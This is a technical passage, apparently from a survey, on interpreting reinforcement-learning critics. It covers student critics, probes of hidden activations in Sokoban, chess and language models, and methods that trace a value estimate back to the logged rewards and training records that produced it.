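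There is a reasonable case for that assumption. For a given policy and environment, each state has only one correct list of expected rewards. If the teacher's values are accurate and the student follows nearly the same policy, the student's list also correctly explains the teacher's value. The students' Q-values did come close to their teachers' during training. A student that learns from the same experience may even learn the same mistakes. For example, if a student were trained on the pessimistic blackjack agent's small set of hands, its predictions would also overstate the chance of going bust.

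The argument against this is that the student is not trained on the teacher's values. Its targets come from real rewards and its own estimates, and the teacher's policy shows at most how the actions in one state compare. Towers and colleagues measured how closely the Q-values matched but did not train for a match. Training for one would not be enough, because a correct total does not determine the individual outputs, as their failed attempt with the summed loss showed.

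The original critic may also have no such list of future rewards. A temporal-difference critic learns from one reward and one estimated total for the next state, so nothing in its training requires it to represent the later rewards separately, although Towers writes that agents implicitly compute beliefs about the future when they predict their rewards. The CoinRun critic's value rose near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. A student trained on the same levels could correctly predict a reward from the coin in ten steps, but that prediction would be a poor description of what the original critic responds to.

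On current evidence, the student's output matches what a good predictor with similar experience would predict. That is useful where the original critic is accurate. But people often want an explanation because the critic is wrong, and in those cases the student may be right and so hide the critic's error.

### A test that would separate the two

An experimenter could settle the question with an original critic whose split is known. They would train it with separate components for the chest and the coin, then hide the components and treat it as an ordinary critic with a single output. Its value at K is 7.2, of which 4.5 comes from the chest and 2.7 from the coin. The experimenter would then change the chest's reward to 4 and the coin's to 12, and train a student in the altered world. The true value of K would still be 7.2, but 1.8 would come from the chest and 5.4 from the coin.

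A student that outputs 4.5 and 2.7 matches the original's forecast, while one that outputs 1.8 and 5.4 matches the environment's actual rewards, even though its total for K is the same as the original's. Comparing totals at A and B would expose this change, but smaller errors could be harder to detect. The experiment also needs a control network that gets the same data as the student but has no access to the original critic or its policy. If the control matches the hidden split just as well, the student's agreement with the original comes from the shared data.

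The same reasoning suggests a different way to train the student. Instead of real rewards, it could learn from the rewards that the frozen critic $\hat V$ implies, $\rho(s) = \hat V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(S') \mid s]$. For any critic, accurate or not,

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}[\rho(S_{t+i}) \mid S_t = s] + \gamma^N\, \mathbb{E}[\hat V(S_{t+N}) \mid S_t = s]$$

because all the intermediate values cancel. For the critic that overestimates V(A) at 11, the list for K is [−0.45, 7.65], which adds up to the critic's 7.2 and exposes its inconsistency. The correct list, [0, 7.2], has the same total and would hide it. But the expectations in this formula follow the real dynamics, so the list can show that the critic's values are inconsistent without showing which future visits it had wrongly learned to expect.

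## Probing a critic's hidden states for the outcome it expects

Retraining a critic to output its forecast leaves open what the original critic expected. A probe leaves the critic unchanged and looks for the forecast in its hidden activations. The usual probe is linear. For each possible answer $k$, such as "the agent will open the chest" or "it will not", it calculates a score from the activations $h$:

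$$\ell_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit its weights to activations recorded from many runs, each labeled with what happened later, and then test the probe on new runs. A high test score shows that the activations contain information about the outcome, but the critic may not use that information to compute the value.

### Why a good score can mislead

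A network can carry information that never affects its output. The critic that relies on the lamp might still pass the key flag into its hidden layers, where a probe would find it.

A probe can also learn to do the task itself. If the activations preserve the layout of a maze, a powerful enough probe can work out the route even if the network never did. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they assign random labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If that probe also does well, the original probe's score may reflect its own capacity to learn.

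The probe may also read a correlate, such as the lamp instead of the key. An input baseline helps here. Researchers train a second probe on the raw input, or on simple features of it, and measure how much the hidden layer adds. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score available from simple inputs the floor and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The useful measure is how much of the gap a probe closes:

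$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg applied this to a network that predicts moves in Othello, where players flip each other's discs. A baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores all flips gets 80 percent of squares right. An earlier linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty got only 74 percent, so its score isn't evidence that the network tracks flips. A linear probe for whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent got 99 percent, compared with a baseline of 81 percent for that task.

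To test whether the network uses what a probe finds, which baselines can't show, researchers push the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes as predicted. They compare the effect with that of a push of the same size in a random direction, as *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) does for an agent's actions.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) applies both parts of this procedure to an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no explicit model of the game to plan with.

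They probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode.

The smallest probes read the 32 activations at a single square and had only 160 parameters, so they had little capacity to learn the game. Bush and colleagues trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, they used a score that gives all five answers equal weight. The probes scored far higher than baseline probes that read the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input improved the baseline probes a lot but the hidden-state probes very little, so the network seems to store information about each square's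 future in the activations at that square. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, so the agent may have been using the time to plan.

They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, for either the agent or a box. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations on the short route, and the direction of travel at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

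| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often on the agent's route, and their success varied widely between random probes. Some probably just disrupted the short route. The box edits in layer 3 are more convincing because random directions almost never worked there.

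In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another Sokoban network of the same design and found that they could read plans directly from individual channels, without a probe. They also tested how often editing the network's activations made the agent take a chosen alternative action. Editing along the direction of a box-movement probe worked 82.5 percent of the time, but using an agent-movement probe worked only 20.7 percent of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels themselves worked 53.2 percent of the time. Their explanation is that these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. A plan that is easy to decode can therefore affect the agent's actions only in some situations.

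### From a plan to a value

These experiments concern the agent's behaviour and the hidden layers that its actor and critic share. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the same final block computes the next action and the value, so a plan could influence both. But the experiments measured only how the interventions affected the agent's actions.

It would be simple to measure the value as well. A longer route delays the reward, so an edit that makes the agent plan a longer route should lower the value by a predictable amount. If the only reward were 1 for finishing and the discount were 0.97, a 20-step plan would be worth 0.54 and a 26-step plan 0.45. If the edit changed the route but not the value, the critic must be estimating the value in some other way, perhaps from the number of boxes still off their targets.

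An accurate value can also fail to reflect a good plan. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess network whose policy and value outputs share most of their layers. The value output gives an average win probability of 21.6 percent in a set of puzzles where the policy misses the winning move, compared with 63.0 percent in puzzles the policy solves. Yet in 97.0 percent of the missed puzzles, it favours the position after the winning move. The low estimate before the move may still be accurate, because the value output learns to predict results under the network's own play. Even if a probe found the winning move in the shared layers, the value might not depend on it.

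### A probe for the chest and the coin

In the running example, a probe trained on the critic's activations could learn to predict that half the runs from K reach the chest and half reach the coin. This would show very little, because a probe given only the critic's output could learn that a value of 10 means the chest for certain, 6 means the coin for certain, and 7.2 means equal odds. The raw input also identifies each state, so a probe trained on either the output or the input could already get the best possible score. No score from the activations could therefore show that the critic has a separate forecast for each reward.

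A fairer test needs many different rooms, with labels that reflect the critic's own forecast. After the five training episodes, V(K) is based on about 0.39 discounted visits to the chest and 0.11 to the coin. A probe trained on what happens in new runs would instead learn the true figures, 0.45 for each. To find the critic's forecast, an experimenter could record a belief map during training, use it to label some rooms, and test whether the probe predicts the map's entries for other rooms. The most informative rooms would be those where the critic's forecast is wrong.

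The experimenter would then edit the activations. In many critics the value is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, $V = w^\top h + b$. Moving $h$ a distance $a$ along a direction $u$ of length 1 changes the value by

$$\Delta V = a\, w^\top u$$

Suppose one unit in this layer holds the total, 7.2, another holds the expected number of visits to the chest, and the value output weights them 1 and 0. A probe could read the expected visits perfectly, but changing the second unit would leave the value at 7.2. An earlier layer might still have used the expected visits to calculate the total, so the experimenter should edit earlier layers too.

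To show that the critic uses the forecast, the value has to change by the predicted amount. Almost any direction has some overlap with $w$, so a random push would usually change the value too. The predicted amount depends on what replaces the chest. The value should fall by 4.5, to 2.7, if the critic expects nothing in its place, and by only 1.8, to 5.4, if it expects the coin.

Ordinary runs from K can't separate these two cases, because every run that misses the chest reaches the coin. It would help to also train the probe on rooms where the agent has no key, since the agent sometimes finds the chest locked there and gets neither reward. If edits in new rooms then changed the value by 10 per discounted chest visit and 6 per coin visit, that would be strong evidence that the critic computes its value from a forecast of both, but it still wouldn't reveal the reward provenance.

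### Value probes in language models

Much recent work on value probes uses language models. Most of these models don't output a value when in use, so the probe supplies one, usually the probability that the model's answer will be correct.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small nonlinear probe by temporal-difference learning, then removed the hidden units it relied on least. Before the model had written any of its answer, fewer than 1 percent of the units were enough to predict success about as well as the full set. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. The average AUC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for one model it beat the probe on both benchmarks.

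Switching off the top 1 percent of these "value neurons" in a single layer cut a model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37.0 percent, depending on the layer. Switching off the same number of random units had almost no effect. The value neurons clearly matter for solving the problems, but the experiment did not measure value estimates, and switching off any units essential to reasoning could produce the same result. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with units with unusually large activations.

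Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing a value directly. They found features in Llama 3 70B that closely match temporal-difference errors when the model solves simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. They intervened on these features and found that the model uses them to compute both the errors and Q-values. However, the model learned only to predict text, so these are values it computes within a prompt, not the output of a trained critic.

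### Difficulty or the expected outcome?

A probe can predict success just by recognising hard tasks. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) deliberately train a linear probe to do this in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. The probe reads a language model's activations for a prompt and one response, but its training target is the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. It therefore learns how likely the model is to solve the problem, not whether this response is right. On one set of mathematics problems, it predicted success rates better than a separate critic as large as the model. The probe is a useful baseline for training, but it can't explain why one attempt looks more promising than another.

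*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people can confuse predicting a task's difficulty with predicting whether a particular run will fail. In its example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that knows only these failure rates gets an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score. On a set of about 80,000 coding runs, a similar predictor reached 0.945 overall and again exactly 0.50 within tasks.

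They then trained linear probes on the hidden states of two language models that had each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The probes read activations after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, the average AUC was only 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. A feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000, so the method could have detected a strong signal. For one model, the results ruled out an AUC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal. Three simple measures of run length also predicted outcomes better overall than that model's best probe at every checkpoint, although they were no better than guessing within tasks.

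A critic's value should reflect the task's difficulty, though. If an agent solves a task nine times in ten, the correct value at the start is 0.9, even for an attempt that will fail. The value should differ from the task's average success rate only once something happens that makes this attempt better or worse than usual. A low AUC after one turn could therefore mean that the probe missed the signal or that nothing decisive had happened yet. To tell which, an experimenter could restart the agent many times from the same point and measure how often it succeeds, which would show the best any probe could do.

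Li and colleagues tested a mathematics critic this way and found that it missed large changes in the success rate. During training, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but a smaller share of the variation in its estimates occurred within a response. They saw similar flattening in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid with holes, and the flattening got worse as the grid grew. A probe that mostly picks up difficulty could explain such a critic faithfully. It would mislead only someone who took it as evidence that the critic had noticed a mistake.

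Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that a probe can detect more than the difficulty of the question. They trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of an answer changes the chance of success. Using it to choose among four candidate continuations at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3 percent on the mathematics test, compared with 66.1 percent for choosing at random. The candidates all continue the same answer, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the gain.

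### Critics that write before they score

Probes might seem unnecessary for recent critics that write out their reasoning. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built such a critic for a language model that solves mathematics problems. The critic reads a partial solution, writes about the problem's difficulty, the solver's ability and any errors, then scores the chance of success from 0 to 10. On new partial solutions, its mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for a conventional critic.

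In one example, the score fell from 6 to 1 after the solver wrongly rejected a valid solution, and the critic's text identified the mistake. The critic writes the text first, so the text can influence the score. But training rewards only a valid and accurate score. If $\hat v$ is the score divided by 10 and $r$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the critic's reward is

$$R = 1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

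When the true chance of success is 60 percent, a score of 6 earns 0.76 on average, whether the text describes a real error or an invented one.

The score may also depend on things the text leaves out. The prompt includes the solver's size and its recent average success rate. In a separate comparison, removing this information raised the critic's error from 0.051 to 0.058, so it probably affects some scores. An experimenter could change the stated success rate from 0.29 to 0.60, keep the partial solution the same, and let the critic write a new assessment. If the score rose but the text still covered only the algebra, the text would be an incomplete explanation of the score. The experimenter could also replace the sentence that identifies an error with one that approves the step. If the score stayed at 1, the critic must have based it on something other than that sentence.

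## Tracing a value to the training experience that produced it

Belief maps, decomposed critics and probes are all used to identify the rewards a critic expects, whereas the training record, if one exists, contains the rewards it learned from. For one kind of critic, simple algebra can trace a value back to every reward in that record. For most other critics, tracing a value requires a full replay of the record or an approximation, and researchers designed most approximations to explain a policy's behaviour rather than a critic's estimates.

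### A value as a weighted sum of logged rewards

Least-squares temporal-difference learning fits a critic to a fixed log in a single calculation. The critic is linear, so $V(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $w$ holds their weights. For each logged step $t$, let $\phi_t$ be the features of the state the agent left, $\phi'_t$ those of the state it reached (all zeros if the episode ended) and $r_t$ the reward. The method looks for the weights at which the temporal-difference updates over the whole log cancel out:

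$$\sum_t \phi_t\,[\,r_t + \gamma\,\phi_t'^{\top} w - \phi_t^\top w\,] = 0$$

Moving the terms that contain $w$ to one side gives

$$A w = \sum_t \phi_t\, r_t, \qquad A = \sum_t \phi_t\,(\phi_t - \gamma \phi'_t)^\top$$

If $A$ has an inverse, we can solve for $w$ and multiply by $\phi(s)$:

$$V(s) = \sum_t \big[\phi(s)^\top A^{-1} \phi_t\big]\, r_t$$

The bracketed term depends on which states the agent visited, but not on any reward. Each logged reward therefore contributes its size times a fixed weight, and these contributions add up exactly to the value. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) gives the same solution for action values. It also shows that when a critic averages over similar past situations, its values are a matrix times the list of rewards.

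Suppose the log for the running example holds four episodes from K, two that end at the chest and two that end at the coin. With one feature per state, in the order K, A, B,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1.8 & -1.8 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the first row of $A^{-1}$ is (0.25, 0.225, 0.225). Each chest reward contributes 0.225 × 10 = 2.25 to V(K), and each coin reward contributes 0.225 × 6 = 1.35. The four steps out of K have a weight of 0.25 but a reward of 0. The total is 2 × 2.25 + 2 × 1.35 = 7.2.

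Both chest rewards count equally here because the method ignores the order of the episodes. In the step-by-step critic with a step size of 0.5, the first chest reward contributed 1.6875 and the second contributed 2.25. A reward's contribution therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the log.

The two chest weights add up to 0.45, the expected discounted number of visits to the chest from K. When every state has its own feature, adding up the provenance for each source gives the future-reward shares for the environment as recorded in the log. This no longer holds when states share features. Suppose K and another room, L, have the same features, and the log also holds four episodes in which the agent walks from L to a gem worth 2. Both rooms then get a value of 0.9 × (2 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 8 = 4.5. The gems contribute 0.9 of the 4.5, although no path leads from K to a gem.

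### Deleting an episode or setting its reward to zero

For the step-by-step critic, deleting an update and setting its reward to zero had different effects. The same is true of least-squares learning:

| Change to the four-episode log | V(K) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Set one chest reward to zero | 4.95 | −2.25 |
| Delete one chest episode | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| Delete only the walk from K in that episode | 6.6 | −0.6 |
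| Delete only the opening of the chest | 7.2 | 0 |
| Set one coin reward to zero | 5.85 | −1.35 |
| Delete one coin episode | 7.8 | +0.6 |

As before, setting the reward to zero removes exactly what the reward had contributed. Deleting the episode leaves a log in which the chest always gives a reward of 10 but the agent reaches it only once in three tries. The chest now seems just as rewarding but harder to reach, so the whole drop in value comes from deleting the walk, which earned no reward.

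The algebra shows the difference clearly. Let $u_j = \phi(s)^\top A^{-1}\phi_j$ be the weight of step $j$, and let $\delta_j$ be the temporal-difference error that the finished critic still makes on that step. Then

$$\Delta V_{\text{zero}} = -u_j\, r_j, \qquad \Delta V_{\text{delete}} = -\frac{u_j\, \delta_j}{1 - h_j}, \qquad h_j = (\phi_j - \gamma\phi'_j)^\top A^{-1}\phi_j$$

The second formula comes from a standard rule for updating a matrix inverse, which Gottesman and colleagues use to avoid refitting the critic for every deletion. For one walk to the chest, $u_j$ and $h_j$ are both 0.25 and the error is 9 − 7.2 = 1.8, which gives −0.25 × 1.8 / 0.75 = −0.6. For the chest opening, the error is 0 because the critic predicts 10 and the log contains another opening with a reward of 10.

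Setting a reward to zero therefore measures what that reward contributes to the value, while deleting a step measures how far the step departs from what the rest of the log predicts. The two results can have opposite signs. For example, a coin reward contributes 1.35 to V(K), but deleting its episode raises V(K) because the coin is the worse of the two outcomes.

Deletion effects also can't divide a value among its sources. The four episodes' effects add up to 0, not 7.2, and deleting both chest episodes lowers V(K) by 1.8, more than twice the effect of deleting one. Setting both chest rewards to zero lowers it by 4.5, exactly twice the effect of setting one to zero. To trace a value to the rewards it came from, it is therefore better to change the rewards and leave the steps in place. Deletion is more useful for checking whether an estimate depends too heavily on one unusual record.

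### Replaying a driving agent's mistakes

The algebra works because the policy is fixed. But Q-learning updates each estimate from the highest Q-value in the next state, so changing one reward can change which action has the highest value. Someone with the full log can still replay it, as *D'BEAST*, published in November 2026, does for an agent that learned to drive in the CARLA simulator. The agent keeps a table of Q-values for combinations of seven coarse features, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest object, and chooses one of nine steering and pedal actions every 0.2 seconds.

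The log records the step size of every update, so replaying it unchanged reproduces the trained table exactly. The experiment compares three replays. FULL keeps every update. SKIP omits every update that involved a safety event, such as leaving the road or driving too close to an object. NEUTRALIZE keeps those updates but removes the penalty for the event, which is 100 for leaving the road and 1 for a minor hazard.

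The hardest task is a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. FULL reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, and SKIP and NEUTRALIZE reached it from none. In two simpler stages, keeping the events without their penalties (NEUTRALIZE) reduced success more than omitting them (SKIP). On a loop without obstacles, FULL reached the goal 40 times, SKIP 27 times and NEUTRALIZE 9 times. With a pedestrian, the figures were 34, 32 and 10. NEUTRALIZE probably did worse because the agent also earns reward for every metre of progress, so without the penalty, an update from a dangerous manoeuvre can make it look attractive.

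*D'BEAST* also examines individual decisions. It takes a state shortly before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE fails and looks for the smallest group of logged events that makes FULL choose another action there. For 46 of 47 such decisions, removing or neutralising a small group made FULL choose the same action as the failing policy. A single event was enough for 25 of the 47.

In one example, the agent brakes and steers left at a junction where it could have driven straight on. Its Q-value for braking left is 6.14 higher than for driving straight. In training episode 435, driving straight from this state had taken it off the road. Without the update from that step, the margin becomes −1.49 and the agent drives straight. With the update but without its penalty, the margin is 0.48 and the agent still brakes left. The penalty therefore raises the margin by 5.66. The rest of the update, which includes the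 end of the episode and the loss of any later reward, raises it by another 1.97.

An event with no reward can still affect learning. In FrozenLake, falling into a hole ends the episode with a reward of 0, so neutralising it changes nothing. But when *D'BEAST* omitted the falls, the agent's success rate dropped from 11.0 to 7.5 percent. The agent had learned from the falls that some moves end the episode without reward, much as the critic learned from the unrewarded walks from K how often the agent reaches the chest.

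The driving results have several limits. The safety events make up 22 percent of the updates in the last stage, and there was no comparison run that removed an equal number of ordinary updates, so some of the damage may come from the number of updates removed. Many choices were also close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so a small edit could reverse them. Ordinary experiences also affected decisions. The log contained ordinary experiences of the agent trying the alternative action for 26 decisions, and removing them changed 6 of those decisions. Each stage had only one training run.

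The method explains choices between actions, so a logged event that raised every Q-value in a state equally would have no effect on its margins. But the replay produces the whole table of Q-values, so an explainer could also explain a state's value by comparing its highest Q-value with and without each penalty. A larger obstacle is that this kind of exact replay works only for tables. Networks need approximations, which could be tested on a table by comparing their results with those of an exact replay.

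### Suspicious records in a hospital

Gottesman and colleagues do explain a value estimate, but not one from a critic that trains an actor. They study off-policy evaluation, which estimates a proposed policy's value from data collected under a different policy. This is common in medicine, where trying a poor policy could hurt patients. Their estimator bootstraps as a critic does, and they measure each logged step's influence on the estimate by deleting that step.

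The researchers applied the method to 346 intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The reward depended on the next blood pressure reading. Deleting any one of six steps, out of 6,863 logged, changed the estimate by more than 5 percent, and deleting one of those six changed it by 29 percent. In that step, a patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged and nobody had given any treatment. A doctor looked at the surrounding readings and concluded that the low value was either a measurement error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. After the researchers replaced the low value with the patient's last normal reading, the step no longer had a large influence.

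Deletion suits this purpose, since the question was whether the estimate relied on a bad record. The same figures would poorly explain which rewards produced the value. If only one path in the data leads to a large reward, deleting any link in it cuts the reward off, so every link gets the full influence, including links with no reward of their own. Gottesman and colleagues recommend showing the expert only one link of such a path.

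They also distinguish their definition from one that Munos and Moore introduced in 2002, which measures how the value function changes when the reward at a particular state changes. The earlier definition is closer to the question of which rewards a value came from, but it concerns the reward at a state rather than a single logged event.

Influence also depends on the estimator. In a cancer simulation, Gottesman and colleagues analysed one dataset with three estimators that reweight whole episodes or steps, and the five most influential patient histories were different for each. *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a trajectory's contribution to a trained policy's performance similarly depends on the learning algorithm. It compared each training trajectory's Shapley value with how much information the trajectory contained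 about the system. With a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the correlation was −0.38, so more informative trajectories tended to have lower Shapley values. Rescaling the inputs to stabilise learning changed the correlation to +0.29.

### Retraining without a group of episodes

Deleting one trajectory at a time and retraining is too slow for most agents. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, group similar trajectories and delete a whole group at once. Their method applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and collects nothing itself:

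1. A sequence model turns each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar lists.
3. The researchers train a new agent without each cluster, keeping all other settings the same.
4. For a given state, they find the clusters whose removal changes the chosen action the most.
5. If several clusters tie, they pick the one whose removal changes the dataset least.

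The method explains the policy's action. In a small grid world, it divided 60 trajectories into 10 clusters. It also produced 8 clusters for the Atari game Seaquest and 10 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Some clusters matched recognisable behaviour, such as falling into lava or refilling oxygen.

Deshmukh and colleagues report the estimated value of the initial state, but only to compare the retrained agents with the original. They generally expect this estimate to fall when the agent has less data. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) found in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study* that it fell in the grid world, Seaquest and Breakout, but not in HalfCheetah or the Atari game Q*bert.

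A fall in the initial value would be weak evidence of where the value came from anyway. An agent that picks the best route in its data can switch to the next best when a cluster is removed. Without the chest episodes, its V(K) would fall by only 3.6, as in the Shapley example, although all 9 came from the chest's reward. Removing episodes that end in lava could raise the value, if the agent no longer learns about the danger.

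The method also attributes each decision to a single cluster, even if two clusters trained the same behavior. If either cluster is enough to produce the decision, removing just one leaves it unchanged, so both look irrelevant.

Deshmukh and colleagues argue that people need this kind of help because their guesses are unreliable. In their study of a simple navigation task, people misidentified the factors behind an agent's decision 30 percent of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could not confirm the human study's results. In a separate replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) found that the method worked but that people had more trouble interpreting its explanations in complex environments.

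Two later methods explain the policy. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to segments of trajectories rather than whole trajectories, because a long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours. *TREX* (2026) applies trajectory attribution to agents with several objectives.

### Training two halves of a network

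Agents that learn online often store their experiences in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. Measuring each experience's influence by retraining without it would require about as many training runs as there are experiences. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, avoid retraining by assigning each experience a random half of the network. A mask switches off the other half whenever the agent trains on that experience. To estimate the experience's influence, they reverse the mask and run only the half that never trained on it directly.

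Hiraoka and colleagues tested this method on the critics and policies of four simulated robots. For the critic, they checked whether the half of the network that trained on an experience had a smaller temporal-difference error on it than the other half. It did for more than 90 percent of experiences in every environment. The corresponding policy test succeeded for more than 70 percent of experiences in one environment and for more than 80 or 90 percent in the others. For a humanoid robot, the calculation took about 1.6 days, compared with an estimated 462 days for retraining. Both times are for groups of 5,000 experiences, so the method doesn't single out one reward.

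The influence scores were then used to repair poor critics. In the two worst of ten humanoid runs, switching to the half-network that excluded the most harmful group of experiences cut a measure of Q-value error from about 30 to about 20. Some of this gain could come from choosing the best of many half-networks. The harmful experiences tended to be old. The critic also seemed to overfit its earliest experiences, while the policy showed no clear tendency to do so. A critic's values may therefore depend more on early training than its recent behaviour suggests.

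Bootstrapping makes it hard to trust an estimate of an experience's effect on V(K) that subtracts the value given by the half of the network supposedly lacking that experience from the value given by the whole network. Suppose the chest opening from episode 1 trains one half of the network and raises V(A) there. A later walk from K to A has a different random mask, which shares about half of its active weights with the chest opening's mask. The target for K therefore reflects the chest reward, and the update spreads the reward's influence to weights that the opening never trained. The proof that the other half is unaffected assumes that each half depends mainly on its own experience and that the influence of the others is negligible. The temporal-difference test can't detect how far a reward has spread to other states, because it checks only whether the network fits an experience.

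### Following gradients through training

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, use a cheaper estimate called TracIn. Researchers developed it for ordinary supervised learning. It asks whether the update from a training record moves the weights in a direction that raises a chosen target $f$. If $\ell(\theta, z)$ is the loss on record $z$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one update raises $f$ by roughly

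$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z)$$

and adding this up over the updates that use $z$ gives its score. PPO collects a batch of experience, trains on it and then discards it, so Hu and colleagues calculate the scores within one such round. Their targets are the log-probability of a chosen action and an approximation of the agent's return. Both concern the policy.

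One of their findings nevertheless involves the critic, which PPO uses to estimate each action's advantage, or how much better the action is than the policy's average. In FrozenLake, Hu and colleagues compared these estimates with averages from many simulated runs. The records that most harmed learning often had advantage estimates that were far off and had the wrong sign, so the agent learned to repeat poor moves and avoid good ones.

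Using V(K) as TracIn's target would be easy but would not give the reward provenance. In a table, an update changes V(K) only when the agent leaves K. In the running example's five training episodes, three walks changed V(K), by 2.25, 0.225 and 2.1375. TracIn would divide the total of 4.6125 among these walks, all of which had a reward of 0. Every chest and coin reward would get a score of 0, because those rewards changed only V(A) and V(B). In a network, the rewards would usually get some credit, but only because the inputs for A and K affect some of the same weights.

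To give the rewards their credit, a method has to follow each change through later updates. For a table, let $g(s)$ be the amount by which V(s) would change if one particular logged reward were larger by 1. All the entries start at 0, and every update from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ also changes $g$:

$$g(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,g(s) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{1} + \gamma\, g(s')\,]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 at the step that received the reward and 0 at every other step. For the chest opening in episode 1, $g(A)$ becomes 0.5. The walk in episode 3 sets $g(K)$ to 0.225, and the next opening halves $g(A)$ to 0.25. The walk to the coin in episode 4 halves $g(K)$ to 0.1125. In episode 5, $g(K)$ becomes 0.5 × 0.1125 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.16875. Multiplying this by the reward of 10 gives the correct contribution, 1.6875.

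This is the update for a belief map, but with a separate map for each training event instead of one entry for each state. An agent with a small table could therefore record, as it learns, which rewards its values came from. With many states and rewards, the record would quickly become too large, although a designer could group the rewards by source or training period.

*RL-IF*, from October 2026, follows changes through training in a similar way for PPO policies. Its quantity $\Delta$ is the change in the network's weights caused by giving one record less influence. Removing record $z$ from an update with $b$ records starts it at $(\eta/b)\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z)$, and each later update transforms it:

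$$\Delta \leftarrow \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{b} H\Big)\Delta + B\,\Delta_0$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, so the first term shows how a shift in the weights alters later updates on the same data. $\Delta_0$ is the shift at the start of the current round of training. $B$ describes how a change in the policy would change the data it collects. The second term applies only to later rounds, because the data for the current round already exist.

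*RL-IF* tests the scores by removing groups of records, retraining over two rounds with newly collected data, and ranking the groups by the size of the effect. It then measures how well the method predicted this ranking, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the results were about 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. This is a clear improvement, but the predicted ranking is still only weakly related to the real one. Even so, filtering out the records that the scores marked as harmful reduced the amount of new experience the agent needed by an average of 42.8 percent.

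The target is again an approximation of the policy's return. Adapting the method to a critic would require a new target and also differentiating the estimate for the next state, which temporal-difference training usually treats as a constant when it calculates the gradient. Without that change, the attribution method would lose the only path by which a chest reward reaches K in a table.

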